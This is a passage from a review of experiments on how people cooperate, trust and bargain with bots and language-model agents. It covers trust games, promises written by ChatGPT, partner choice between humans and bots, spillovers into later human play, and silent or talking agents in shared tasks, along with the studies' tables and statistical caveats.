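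How often people kept their own promises fits this explanation. Most people who made a commitment to GPT-5.2 before a repeated game kept it in the next round, whereas people kept only 32 per cent of their agreements with the cooperative agents. The same contrast appears when people play each other. People kept 55 per cent of their agreements with other people in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, while human pairs in the repeated game run by Anwar and Georgalos cooperated after 85 per cent of their commitments. The payoffs can't easily explain this, because breaking an agreement was less tempting in the one-shot game, where it raised a person's score for the round by a seventh (from 70 to 80), than in the repeated game, where it raised the score by nearly a quarter (from 30 to 37).

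The two experiments also differed in country, language model and how the researchers counted promises, so repetition may not explain the whole contrast. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied retaliation within the same game. Oudah and colleagues found more cooperation with S#, a bot that usually retaliated, than with the more lenient EEE# when the bots spoke politely or without emotion, though the difference was barely significant. Makovi and colleagues no longer detected a machine penalty in their public goods game once players could both reward and punish one another.

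Anwar and Georgalos found that after someone defected on GPT-5.2, it punished them for longer than people did. Its promise to cooperate came with a threat, so even a selfish person who believed it had a reason to cooperate. But in a single round, a selfish person who believed a cooperative agent learned only that defecting would earn 80 points instead of 40.

If people really did cooperate more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, repetition can't explain it, because neither kind of agent would meet the same person again and so couldn't punish someone who defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents behaved more like people, who are willing to cooperate but not with everyone, and that this evoked the norms people follow with one another. After the game, people who had played with fair agents guessed on average that 54 per cent of other participants' choices had been cooperative,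 compared with 39 per cent for those who had played with cooperative agents and 37 per cent for those in human pairs. People may have cooperated because they thought others did, or they may have based their guesses on their own choices.

People may also not have treated the ten machines as separate partners. They met one "intelligent machine" after another, all with the same persona, and may have felt that they were dealing with a single system. If so, they may have taken a fair agent's occasional defection as a warning that machines won't tolerate exploitation. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they saw it that way, or what they expected each partner to do.

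### When promises cost nothing to write

Language models also make it easier for people to make promises to one another. If anyone can produce a sincere-sounding promise with one click, the person receiving it may trust it less. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues tested this in *Trust in times of AI* (2023) with 1,082 people, who played an online version of Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. Player A could stay out and get £1.25, or come in and let player B choose between keeping all the money and rolling a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of £3.

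Some pairs couldn't communicate. In a second group, B could write A a message. In a third, B could either write a message or choose from five promises composed by ChatGPT. A knew that these promises were available but not whether B had used one. In a separate test, 99 people could not reliably tell ChatGPT's promises from those written by people.

| | No messages | B's own words only | Own words or ChatGPT's |
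|---|---|---|---|
| **B made a promise** | | 56% | 82% |
| **A came in after a promise** | | 62% | 57% |
| **B chose to roll after making a promise** | | 79% | 78% |
| **A came in, all pairs** | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| **B chose to roll, all pairs** | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| **A came in and B chose to roll** | 19% | 39% | 42% |

ChatGPT had written 129 of the 148 promises in the third group. People kept these promises just as often as those they wrote themselves. This surprised the researchers, who had expected untrustworthy people to be the ones who left the writing to ChatGPT. The result also differs from Charness and Dufwenberg's finding that a single ready-made promise worked much less well than free-form notes, perhaps because people here could choose among several persuasive messages.

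Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that promises became more common but less believed, and that the two effects cancelled out. The increase in promises is clear, but the evidence that people believed them less is weaker. After receiving a promise, players in A's position guessed that 57 per cent of Bs would roll when ChatGPT's help was available, compared with 63 per cent when it wasn't (p = 0.058). The share who came in after a promise was 57 per cent with ChatGPT available and 62 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

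People in both groups were too suspicious, since nearly four in five promises were honest. A does better on average by coming in if B is more than 50 per cent likely to roll, because £3 × 5/6 × 0.5 equals the £1.25 that A gets for staying out. The average guess was 57 per cent, not far above that point, so a little more doubt could lead many people to turn down a partner who would have kept their word.

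The bot in this experiment only supplied the words. A human decided whether to keep the promise, felt any guilt from breaking it, and kept the money. So the results don't show how much people believe a bot that makes its own decisions. People can't count on guilt to make such a bot keep its promises and have to judge it by its record. GPT-5.2's partners could see that record grow each round, but player A had to decide from a single message.

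## What happens when people can choose between human and bot partners?

When labels showed which partners were bots, people at first preferred humans. After several rounds they preferred the bots, which returned much more money. Without labels, people chose humans and bots about equally often at first and passed up much of what the bots would have paid them.

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters decided who played with whom. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let people choose between partners after reading their messages. The lead author, Yaomin Jiang, is not the Guanxuan Jiang who put three labels on the same language model. The paper covers three experiments with 975 people. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, an earlier conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann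 and colleagues, covers the first two, with 675 people.

The game is a trust game with competition. Each round involves one selector, who has money to invest, and two candidates, who want to receive it:

1. The selector gets 10 points and can send the candidates a question, such as how many points they will return.
2. Each candidate writes a reply to win the selector over. The selector and the rival candidate can both read it.
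3. The selector keeps the 10 points or gives them to one candidate, in which case they triple to 30. Each candidate decides how many of the 30 to return if chosen, without knowing whom the selector has picked.
4. The selector guesses how much each candidate will return.
5. The players learn what the selector and the candidates decided.

Participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates and kept the same role throughout. In mixed groups, GPT-4o played five of the ten candidates. Its instructions included a persona and the rules but no strategy, and it had no memory of earlier rounds. The same three players never met twice, so no candidate could build a personal reputation, but selectors could still learn how candidates tended to behave.

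### Generous bots that nobody preferred

In the first experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants whether their group included bots. In the second, they told everyone that some candidates could be bots, but only half of the groups saw icons showing which ones were.

| | Study 1, no labels | Study 2, no labels | Study 2, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Points bots returned** | 19.1 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
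| **Points humans returned** | 11.4 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| **Points selectors expected from bots** | 13.7 | 14.3 | 13.7 in the first two rounds, 18.2 in the last |
| **Points selectors expected from humans** | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 in the first two rounds, 13.4 in the last |
| **Share of investments that went to bots** | 47% | 50% | 41% in the first two rounds, 58% in the last five |

Investing in an unlabelled bot earned a selector about 9 points more than keeping the money, while investing in a human earned about 1 point more. Yet selectors chose humans at least as often. Selectors in these mixed groups earned more than those in all-human groups because half of the candidates were so generous. However, they picked the best available option in only 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent in all-human groups.

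The bots were easy to spot by the length of their replies, which averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people's. In every mixed condition, a selector who always invested in whoever wrote more would have done better than the participants did. Yet participants showed no preference for longer messages, and apparently never worked out that these tended to come from bots.

Jiang and colleagues explain the result with a model of learning. Let B_h and B_b be the returns that a selector expects from humans and bots. After investing in a human who returns R points, the selector updates both:

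B_h ← B_h + α_hh(R − B_h)

B_b ← B_b + α_hb(R − B_h)

The first learning rate, α_hh, measures how much an experience with a human changes what the selector expects from humans, and α_hb measures how much it changes what the selector expects from bots. Suppose a selector expects 13 points from either kind, the two rates are 0.3 and 0.2, and a human returns only 8. The selector then expects 11.5 from humans and 12 from bots, even though no bot was involved. In the same way, a generous bot raises what the selector expects from humans.

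When candidates had no labels, the researchers found this spillover in both directions, and a model in which selectors held one belief about all candidates predicted their guesses just as well. In the first round of Study 1, selectors expected humans to return 11.8 points, and humans returned 12.9. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points, but humans returned 9.7.

The conference paper also tested for a bias against bots and found none. Selectors were no less likely to pick a bot than a human from whom they expected the same return. But this is weak evidence about prejudice, because selectors couldn't tell which candidates were bots. Participants did often suspect that bots were present. After Study 1, 83 per cent of those in mixed groups thought that at least one player was a bot, as did 55 per cent of those in groups without bots.

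### What labels changed

When partners were labelled as human or bot, selectors in the first two rounds invested in a human 53 per cent of the time and in a bot 36 per cent of the time, and otherwise kept their points. They expected slightly more from the bots than from the humans, though the difference could be due to chance. Low expectations of bots therefore don't explain the early preference for humans.

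One explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that selectors care who keeps the points that the chosen candidate doesn't return. A selector who expects 13 points from either candidate may prefer that a person keep the other 17. That would fit the finding by von Schenk and colleagues that people are more generous to a machine when a human receives its earnings.

In the second half of the game, selectors invested in bots in 54 per cent of rounds and in humans in 39 per cent. These averages understate how strong the preferences were. If the computer drew both candidates at random, selectors could choose between a human and a bot in only five rounds out of nine. Assuming that selectors invested equally often whatever the pair, when they had that choice, humans got about 66 per cent of the investments in the first two rounds and bots got about 64 per cent in the last five.

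Labels helped because selectors could credit each return to the right kind of candidate. A disappointing return from a human no longer lowered their expectations of bots much. On average, selectors with labels earned 2.7 points a round less than the best available payoff, compared with 3.9 points less without labels.

With only 15 groups in each condition, neither the early preference for humans (p = 0.038) nor the later one for bots (p = 0.045) is strong evidence alone. But both appeared again in Study 3, which lasted 18 rounds instead of 10. Selectors who saw labels shifted their points from humans to bots, and the share of rounds in which they invested in a human settled at around 40 per cent. Selectors without labels also came to prefer bots, choosing them 50 per cent of the time in the second half and humans 41 per cent. But when humans disappointed them, they mainly responded by keeping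 their points.

The human candidates did little to win selectors back. In Study 2 they returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often, but in the longer Study 3 their earnings fell. A generous candidate had little to gain because selectors could not recognise that person again and would only think slightly better of humans in general.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people would have got over the label with time alone. In the study, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points, for ten rounds with the same partners. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Everyone was human, but the screen presented some players to the others as AI.

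In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned 73 pence a round and those presented as human earned 88 pence. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. When a player presented as human faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, the partner was the "human" 63 per cent of the time. Exclusion from deals explained less of the gap than the worse terms "AI" players got in the deals they did join, which accounted for about 71 per cent of it. Players offered them less from the start. When a proposer presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, the average offer was 2.4 points to the "AI" and 3.3 to the "human".

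The "AI" players in that experiment were ordinary people, so their partners had no extra generosity to discover. In the trust game, the bots returned over 50% more than humans did, and the early penalty against them reversed. The games differ in other ways, but together they suggest that people need a reason beyond familiarity to change their minds about a labelled bot.

Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the AI was acting for a human. This barely changed the gap (15 pence instead of 16), which doesn't fit well with the idea that people mainly care who gets the money. However, the estimate is imprecise enough that the true reduction could be about half.

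People can learn to favour an AI even when they can't choose their partner. In a repeated trust game in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), people trusted AI and human partners equally at the start, but went on to invest more with the AI and were more willing to continue after an investment failed.

### Was it the words or the money?

Every condition in the three experiments by Jiang and colleagues included messages, so the experiments can show how people come to trust bots that talk, but not whether talking made people trust them more. The bots also differed from the human candidates in two ways at once, writing longer replies and returning about 7 or 8 points more.

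The bots' returns alone could explain why selectors eventually preferred them. Selectors learned the players' decisions after each round, and as they came to expect more from labelled bots, they chose them more often. They might also have come to prefer a labelled bot that was equally generous but could not talk.

The messages probably did make learning easier. Bots consistently returned what they had promised, while people tended to return less, particularly in later rounds. When partners were labeled, selectors came to believe bots' promises and to discount those of humans. They could then use a bot's promise of 20 points to predict its return in that round, rather than relying on the average return. But selectors believed such a promise because earlier bots had kept theirs, so even this benefit depended on how the bots behaved.

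Selectors also did best in rounds where they asked directly about points, and candidates made the most promises in reply to such questions. This doesn't prove that the promises helped, because selectors chose their own questions and shrewder players may have asked better ones.

An experimenter could separate the effect of talking from the effect of returning more points by programming some labelled bots to return 19 points and others 12, and letting half of each kind talk. If talk matters in itself, selectors should prefer talking bots to silent ones that return the same amount. The first round would be especially informative, since selectors would not yet have seen any returns.

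The results may well extend beyond GPT-4o. When the researchers gave the same instructions to other language models, all of them wrote longer replies than people did, and all but a small Mistral model returned more. A bot built to earn money for its owner might be less generous, and people would then learn from the labels to avoid it.

### Do bots change how people treat other people?

Playing with a bot may affect how people behave in their next encounter with a human. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested this in two experiments, with 2,053 and 2,118 Americans. Each person first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. Under either description, the partner was a simple program that sent no messages and always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat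 or moved at random. The participant then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was nearly always a real person.

The table shows how the first partner changed the odds that people would cooperate with the second. A figure below 1 means less cooperation:

| First partner | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Described as a bot, not a human** | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| **Played tit-for-tat, not random moves** | 3.11 | 1.93 |
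| **Always cooperated, instead of random moves** | 1.86 | 1.60 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates these effects. It paired people who had just had the same experience, so two people who had both played with a defecting bot would confirm each other's low expectations. Those who had played with a bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was human. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their earlier experience, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

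If the odds of cooperating are 0.74 times their usual level, someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 per cent of the time cooperates about 53 per cent of the time. The estimate also adjusts for how much each person cooperated in the first ten rounds, which the bot label had already affected. It is therefore not a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

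A partner's behavior and its label as bot or human both affected how much people cooperated, and the two effects were largely independent. By the second experiment's estimates, people were more cooperative after playing with a tit-for-tat bot than after playing with a supposed human who moved at random, but less cooperative than after playing with a supposed human who played tit-for-tat. The benefit of a cooperative first partner faded within about five rounds, while the harm done by a partner who always defected took a few rounds to appear and then lasted.

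Harrell and Traeger attribute the effect of the label partly to empathy. In the second experiment, people about to play with a bot reported less empathy for it, and people who reported less empathy cooperated less with the next partner. Adjusting for empathy moved the estimate from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy could explain only part of the effect. This evidence is correlational, and people who feel little empathy may also cooperate less for other reasons.

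*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, a smaller experiment, found no such carry-over. In it, 236 people played a public goods game in groups that included one bot, labelled as a human or an AI. They then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group, and the label made no detectable difference to whether they cooperated. With fewer than 125 people under each label, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. People also had much less contact with the bot than Harrell and Traeger's participants had with theirs, because it was one of four players and they saw only the group's total contribution.

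Harrell and Traeger point out that an AI that can talk might have a different effect on later cooperation. The closest evidence comes from the partner-choice game, where the unlabelled bots talked. Human candidates returned about as much in groups with these generous bots as in all-human groups. But the bots' generosity led selectors to expect more from people than people gave, and in the longest experiment, the selectors who misjudged candidates most were the most likely to stop investing in anyone.

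## Does talk still help when partners share a goal, and can silent bots do as well?

Two partners who win or lose together have no reason to exploit each other, so promises and threats matter little and talk is mainly useful for sharing information. It helps most when one partner knows something the other can't see or easily find out. When partners lose little by guessing, a silent bot can do as well as a talking one, and simple bots have even helped groups of people without sending a message.

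### Clues split across a table

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), people sorted objects into four bins with a language model as their partner. The players sit on opposite sides of a table, and each can reach only two of the bins and a shared area in the middle. Each also holds only some of the clues to where everything belongs (for instance, that two objects go in the same bin), so neither can work out the answer alone. On each turn, a player can move one object, share a clue or ask for one, so sending a message uses up a turn just as moving an object does.

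Thirty people each played 12 games with versions of Llama 3.1, a small model that the researchers had trained for the task. Participants didn't know which version they had:

| What the agent could do | Games solved | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|
| **Share clues and ask for them** | 92% | 19.0 |
| **Ask, and share only when asked** | 88% | 19.1 |
| **Share but not ask** | 78% | 22.1 |
| **Neither** | 91% | 18.8 |

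The mute agent did about as well as the one that could both share and ask, although with 90 games per version, the talking agent's true advantage could be as large as eight percentage points. The mute agent succeeded by trial and error. It had 3.6 placements rejected per game, compared with 1.9 for the talking agent, which used another 1.9 turns per game on messages. A wrong guess only used up a turn, as a question did. Talking would presumably have had a clearer advantage if mistakes had done serious damage, as when a robot handles something fragile.

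People found the mute agent the most confusing of the four and the agent that could share and ask the least confusing (p = 0.045). They also tried to communicate with the mute agent about three times per game, as often as with the talking one, although it never replied.

The study used the best model for each set of abilities, so the bots differed in more than whether they could talk. The mute one acted without first writing out its reasoning, while the others reasoned in writing. Written reasoning made a large difference when copies of the model played each other. With it, pairs that could share and ask solved 89 per cent of games and mute pairs 54 per cent. Without it, the talking pairs solved 53 per cent and the mute pairs 94 per cent. The study therefore shows that a well-chosen silent agent can match a talking one, but not how much a given agent gains by talking.

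### A maze with private walls

The treasure hunt in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* is a better guide to whether talk helps, because Chen, Fried and Topcu gave the talking agent and the silent one the same planner. A person and an agent share one token in a maze of 9 by 9 squares and take turns to move it one square or leave it where it is. Each player sees a different set of walls, which block only that player's moves, so a route closed to one may be open to the other. Only one player can see the treasure.

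The talking agent takes each turn in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 sorts the person's message into one of nine intents: the five possible moves (including staying put), "accept", "reject", "question" or "no message".
2. If the person has rejected the agent's last suggestion, the agent records that they can't make that move from that square.
3. A search program chooses the agent's own move.
4. The agent suggests a next move for the person, such as "Can you move right?" If the person has asked for a move that a wall prevents, the agent tells them so, and if they have asked a question, GPT-3.5 writes an answer.

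Reducing messages to nine intents loses much of what people write, but makes the messages easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 identified the right intent in 74 per cent of test conversations, but was right in only 53 per cent when it had to predict the next move directly.

The search program uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out 100 imaginary games before each move. It starts by assuming that the person can move in any direction, then leaves out the moves they have rejected. To decide which option to explore next, it gives each one the score

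T/N + √2 × √(ln M / N).

Here N is the number of imaginary games in which the program has tried the option, T is the total reward from those games, and M is the number of games that have reached this choice. The first term is larger for options that have done well, and the second is larger for those the program has hardly tried. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 20 imaginary games have reached a choice between two moves. One move has averaged 0.6 over 15 games and scores 1.23, while the other has averaged 0.5 over five games and scores 1.59. The program therefore tries the second move next, despite its lower average. After 100 imaginary games, the agent makes the move the program has tried most often. If several moves tie, it picks the one the person asked for.

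Once the person says "I can't, there's a wall," the agent stops planning routes through a wall it can't see. The mute agent had no such help, because the planner learns about the person's walls only from rejected suggestions. A more capable silent agent might infer something from its partner's moves. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (2024) describes a helper for the same maze that does this, but tests it only in simulation.

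Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people online to play up to five rounds, each with another person, the talking agent or the mute agent. People reached the treasure in fewer turns with the talking agent than with the mute one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). People with the talking agent also took less time, or about the same, in four rounds, even though those with the mute agent spent no time on messages. The p-value somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treated 630 rounds as independent when the same people had played several of them.

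However, dropouts may have hidden part of the benefit of talking. Only 58 per cent of those who started with the mute agent played the last round, compared with 87 per cent of those with the talking agent. If the people who struggled most left, the rounds that were played make the mute agent look better than it was. The dropouts might also explain why people weren't happier with the talking agent. They rated their satisfaction at 2.8 out of 5 with the talking agent and 3.2 with the mute one, a difference that could be due to chance.

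Human pairs were more efficient than people paired with either agent, and rated their satisfaction at 4.5. They took longer than people with the talking agent in four of the five rounds, but perhaps only because both partners had to type. Their advantage in number of turns was clearest in the fifth round, where a wall on the person's side cut off the treasure. Players had to plan several moves ahead, but the talking agent's suggestions covered only the next move, and it did no better than the mute agent. Still, the talking agent sent about 18 messages a round, twice as many as its human partner, while people in human pairs sent about seven each.

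Earlier evidence that talk helps in shared tasks was much more limited. In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023), eight people did simulated household chores with CoELA, an agent run by GPT-4. They trusted it more and finished in fewer steps when it could talk. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), which used the same household setting, people again trusted an agent that spoke when it needed information more than a silent one. But they complained that an agent that talked constantly held up the work with its questions.

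### When everything is in view

Messages have less to add when partners can watch each other work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people cook burgers in a video-game kitchen with an agent run by GPT-4o mini. Each player could see where the other was, what they were holding and how long every order had left. The researchers varied who could send messages:

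| Who could send messages | People | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 18 | 179 |
| **Only the person** | 17 | 172 |
| **Only the agent** | 17 | 169 |
| **Both** | 16 | 164 |

The scores are averages over two versions of the agent, one of which also tried to infer the person's intentions. A burger earned 15 to 25 points, so the gap between the top and bottom groups is about one burger. The researchers report a significant effect of communication, but the groups were so small and the scores varied so much (standard deviations of 18 to 35 points) that the order of the middle two groups means little.

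Sending a message took effort because people steered their cook with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to write to the agent. Most people who could send messages averaged less than one per game. Most who could receive them said they had trouble paying attention to them and watched the agent instead. Some people said they had avoided a job because the agent announced it was doing it, but in a fast game that benefit apparently didn't make up for the distraction.

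Talk can also lead partners who share a goal to settle on a bad plan. In *TextCraft* (2026), teams of two language models played a strategy game against each other, and the strongest team did worse with chat than without it. The researchers replayed three games and edited the chat so that one teammate objected whenever the other proposed a slow expansion. The pair then kept up with the silent team and used its messages to time joint attacks. No people took part, and each team played only 24 games, so the result mainly illustrates how partners who share a goal can still agree too readily.

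### Bots that sometimes act at random

The best evidence for silent bots in a shared task comes from a group puzzle. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) ran 230 sessions with 4,000 people. In each session, 20 players formed a network, each linked to a few others. Everyone chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour, but players could see only their neighbours' colours. Everyone earned more if the group finished sooner, and nobody got a bonus if it took more than five minutes.

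In 180 of the sessions, bots secretly took three of the places. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot checked whether it had the colour least common among its neighbours, and switched if it didn't. Some bots ignored this rule 10 or 30 per cent of the time and picked a colour at random. The table shows what happened when the bots had the three best-connected places:

| Three best-connected players | Groups that succeeded | Median time |
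|---|---|---|
| **People** | 67% | 232 seconds |
| **Bots, never random** | 60% | 171 seconds |
| **Bots, 10% random** | 85% | 103 seconds |
| **Bots, 30% random** | 50% | 298 seconds |
| **Fixed colours from a known solution** | 90% | 133 seconds |

Bots that acted randomly 10 per cent of the time more than halved the median time. They did about as well as the fixed colours, which the researchers could choose only because they had already solved the whole network.

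Randomness helps because a group can get stuck even when every player chooses sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Any colour either of them picks will match a neighbour's, so neither has a reason to change. If Ann's orange neighbour randomly turns purple, Ann can switch to orange without matching anyone, which ends her conflict with Ben.

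The bots also changed how people played with one another. People around the never-random bots took fewer chances and got stuck for longer, while the 30-per-cent bots made the whole network less stable. With the 10-per-cent bots, well-connected people experimented more and people at the edge of the network experimented less. Conflicts also ended sooner, even between people who had no link to a bot.

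Players only had to respond to the colours around them, so they didn't need to know what these bots were planning, and a bot could help through its moves and position alone. A message would have added little to what Ann could already see. In the Block Dilemma, by contrast, people could have learned from a message what the mute robot meant to do next.

Shirado and Christakis didn't test talking bots, so letting the bots talk might still have helped. *Does communication help people coordinate?* suggests that the benefit would depend on who received the messages. In that experiment, 20 people in a network tried to agree on a single colour. They were no more likely to succeed when they could chat only with their neighbours, but they did better when they could chat with the whole group.

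Exactly what makes a bot helpful is less certain than the headline result suggests. The researchers tested nine combinations of randomness and position, and only one clearly beat the all-human groups. Its p-value of 0.015 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons, though the p-value of 0.005 after adjusting for the difficulty of each network just would be. Groups with bots that acted randomly 30 per cent of the time and sat at the edges of the network had the fastest median time, 71 seconds, but only 70 per cent of those groups succeeded, and their overall results could be due to chance.

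Disclosure may have slowed groups down. The study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, describes 20 further sessions in which labels showed people which of their neighbours were bots. The typical time rose from 103 to 153 seconds. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.435), but with so few sessions, a real slowdown could easily have gone undetected. People were also less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots among them behaved more randomly, so the bots that helped groups most were not the ones people liked best.

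### Bots that change who plays with whom

Silent bots can also help when people are tempted to exploit one another, if the bots can influence who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16 for a 30-round public goods game. In each round, a player could either pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or give nothing to any of them. After each round, a few players could make or cut a link with someone, knowing whether that person had just cooperated.

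In most groups, each person also started with a link to one bot. Some of these bots only played the game, while others always cooperated and also offered people extra chances to change their links:

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **No bots** | 65% | 36% |
| **Links to make or cut, chosen at random** | 67% | 68% |
| **New links to cooperators** | 70% | 32% |
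| **Cuts in links to defectors** | 60% | 79% |

Each row covers only eight groups, but the differences at the end are large. More chances to change partners stopped the usual decline in cooperation, and aiming those chances at defectors raised it above its starting level (p = 0.020).

The payoffs help explain why cutting links worked and adding them didn't. A link to a defector costs a cooperator 5 cents a round and earns them nothing, while the defector gains 10 cents. When the bots introduced people to cooperators, they often gave defectors someone new to exploit. Helping people drop defectors left cooperators linked mostly to one another, and they gradually came to earn more than defectors.

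Bots that made no offers did not stop the decline, whether they always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat gave people little incentive to cooperate, because a person began with about 5.4 neighbours, only one of them a bot. Cooperating with all of them cost about 27 cents a round, and the bot could respond to a defection only by withholding 10 cents.

A single bot with five links also raised cooperation by adapting its offers. It left defectors and attached itself to cooperators, then offered them the chance to drop any defecting neighbours. Once they had none, it offered them links to other cooperators. These introductions made up more than half of its later offers, although a policy of making them from the first round had failed.

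The offers to cut links to defectors also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. By contrast, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a lasting penalty when they told people that their silent partner in the prisoner's dilemma was a bot. One possible reason for the difference is that people could benefit from a bot's help without making a sacrifice for the bot. Most of their neighbours were human, so the rise in cooperation was largely between people.

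These bots sent no messages, but their offers to drop a particular neighbour were themselves suggestions, and they came with the power to carry them out. A bot that is a person's only partner can't make such offers, because it has no one else to introduce and no defector to remove.
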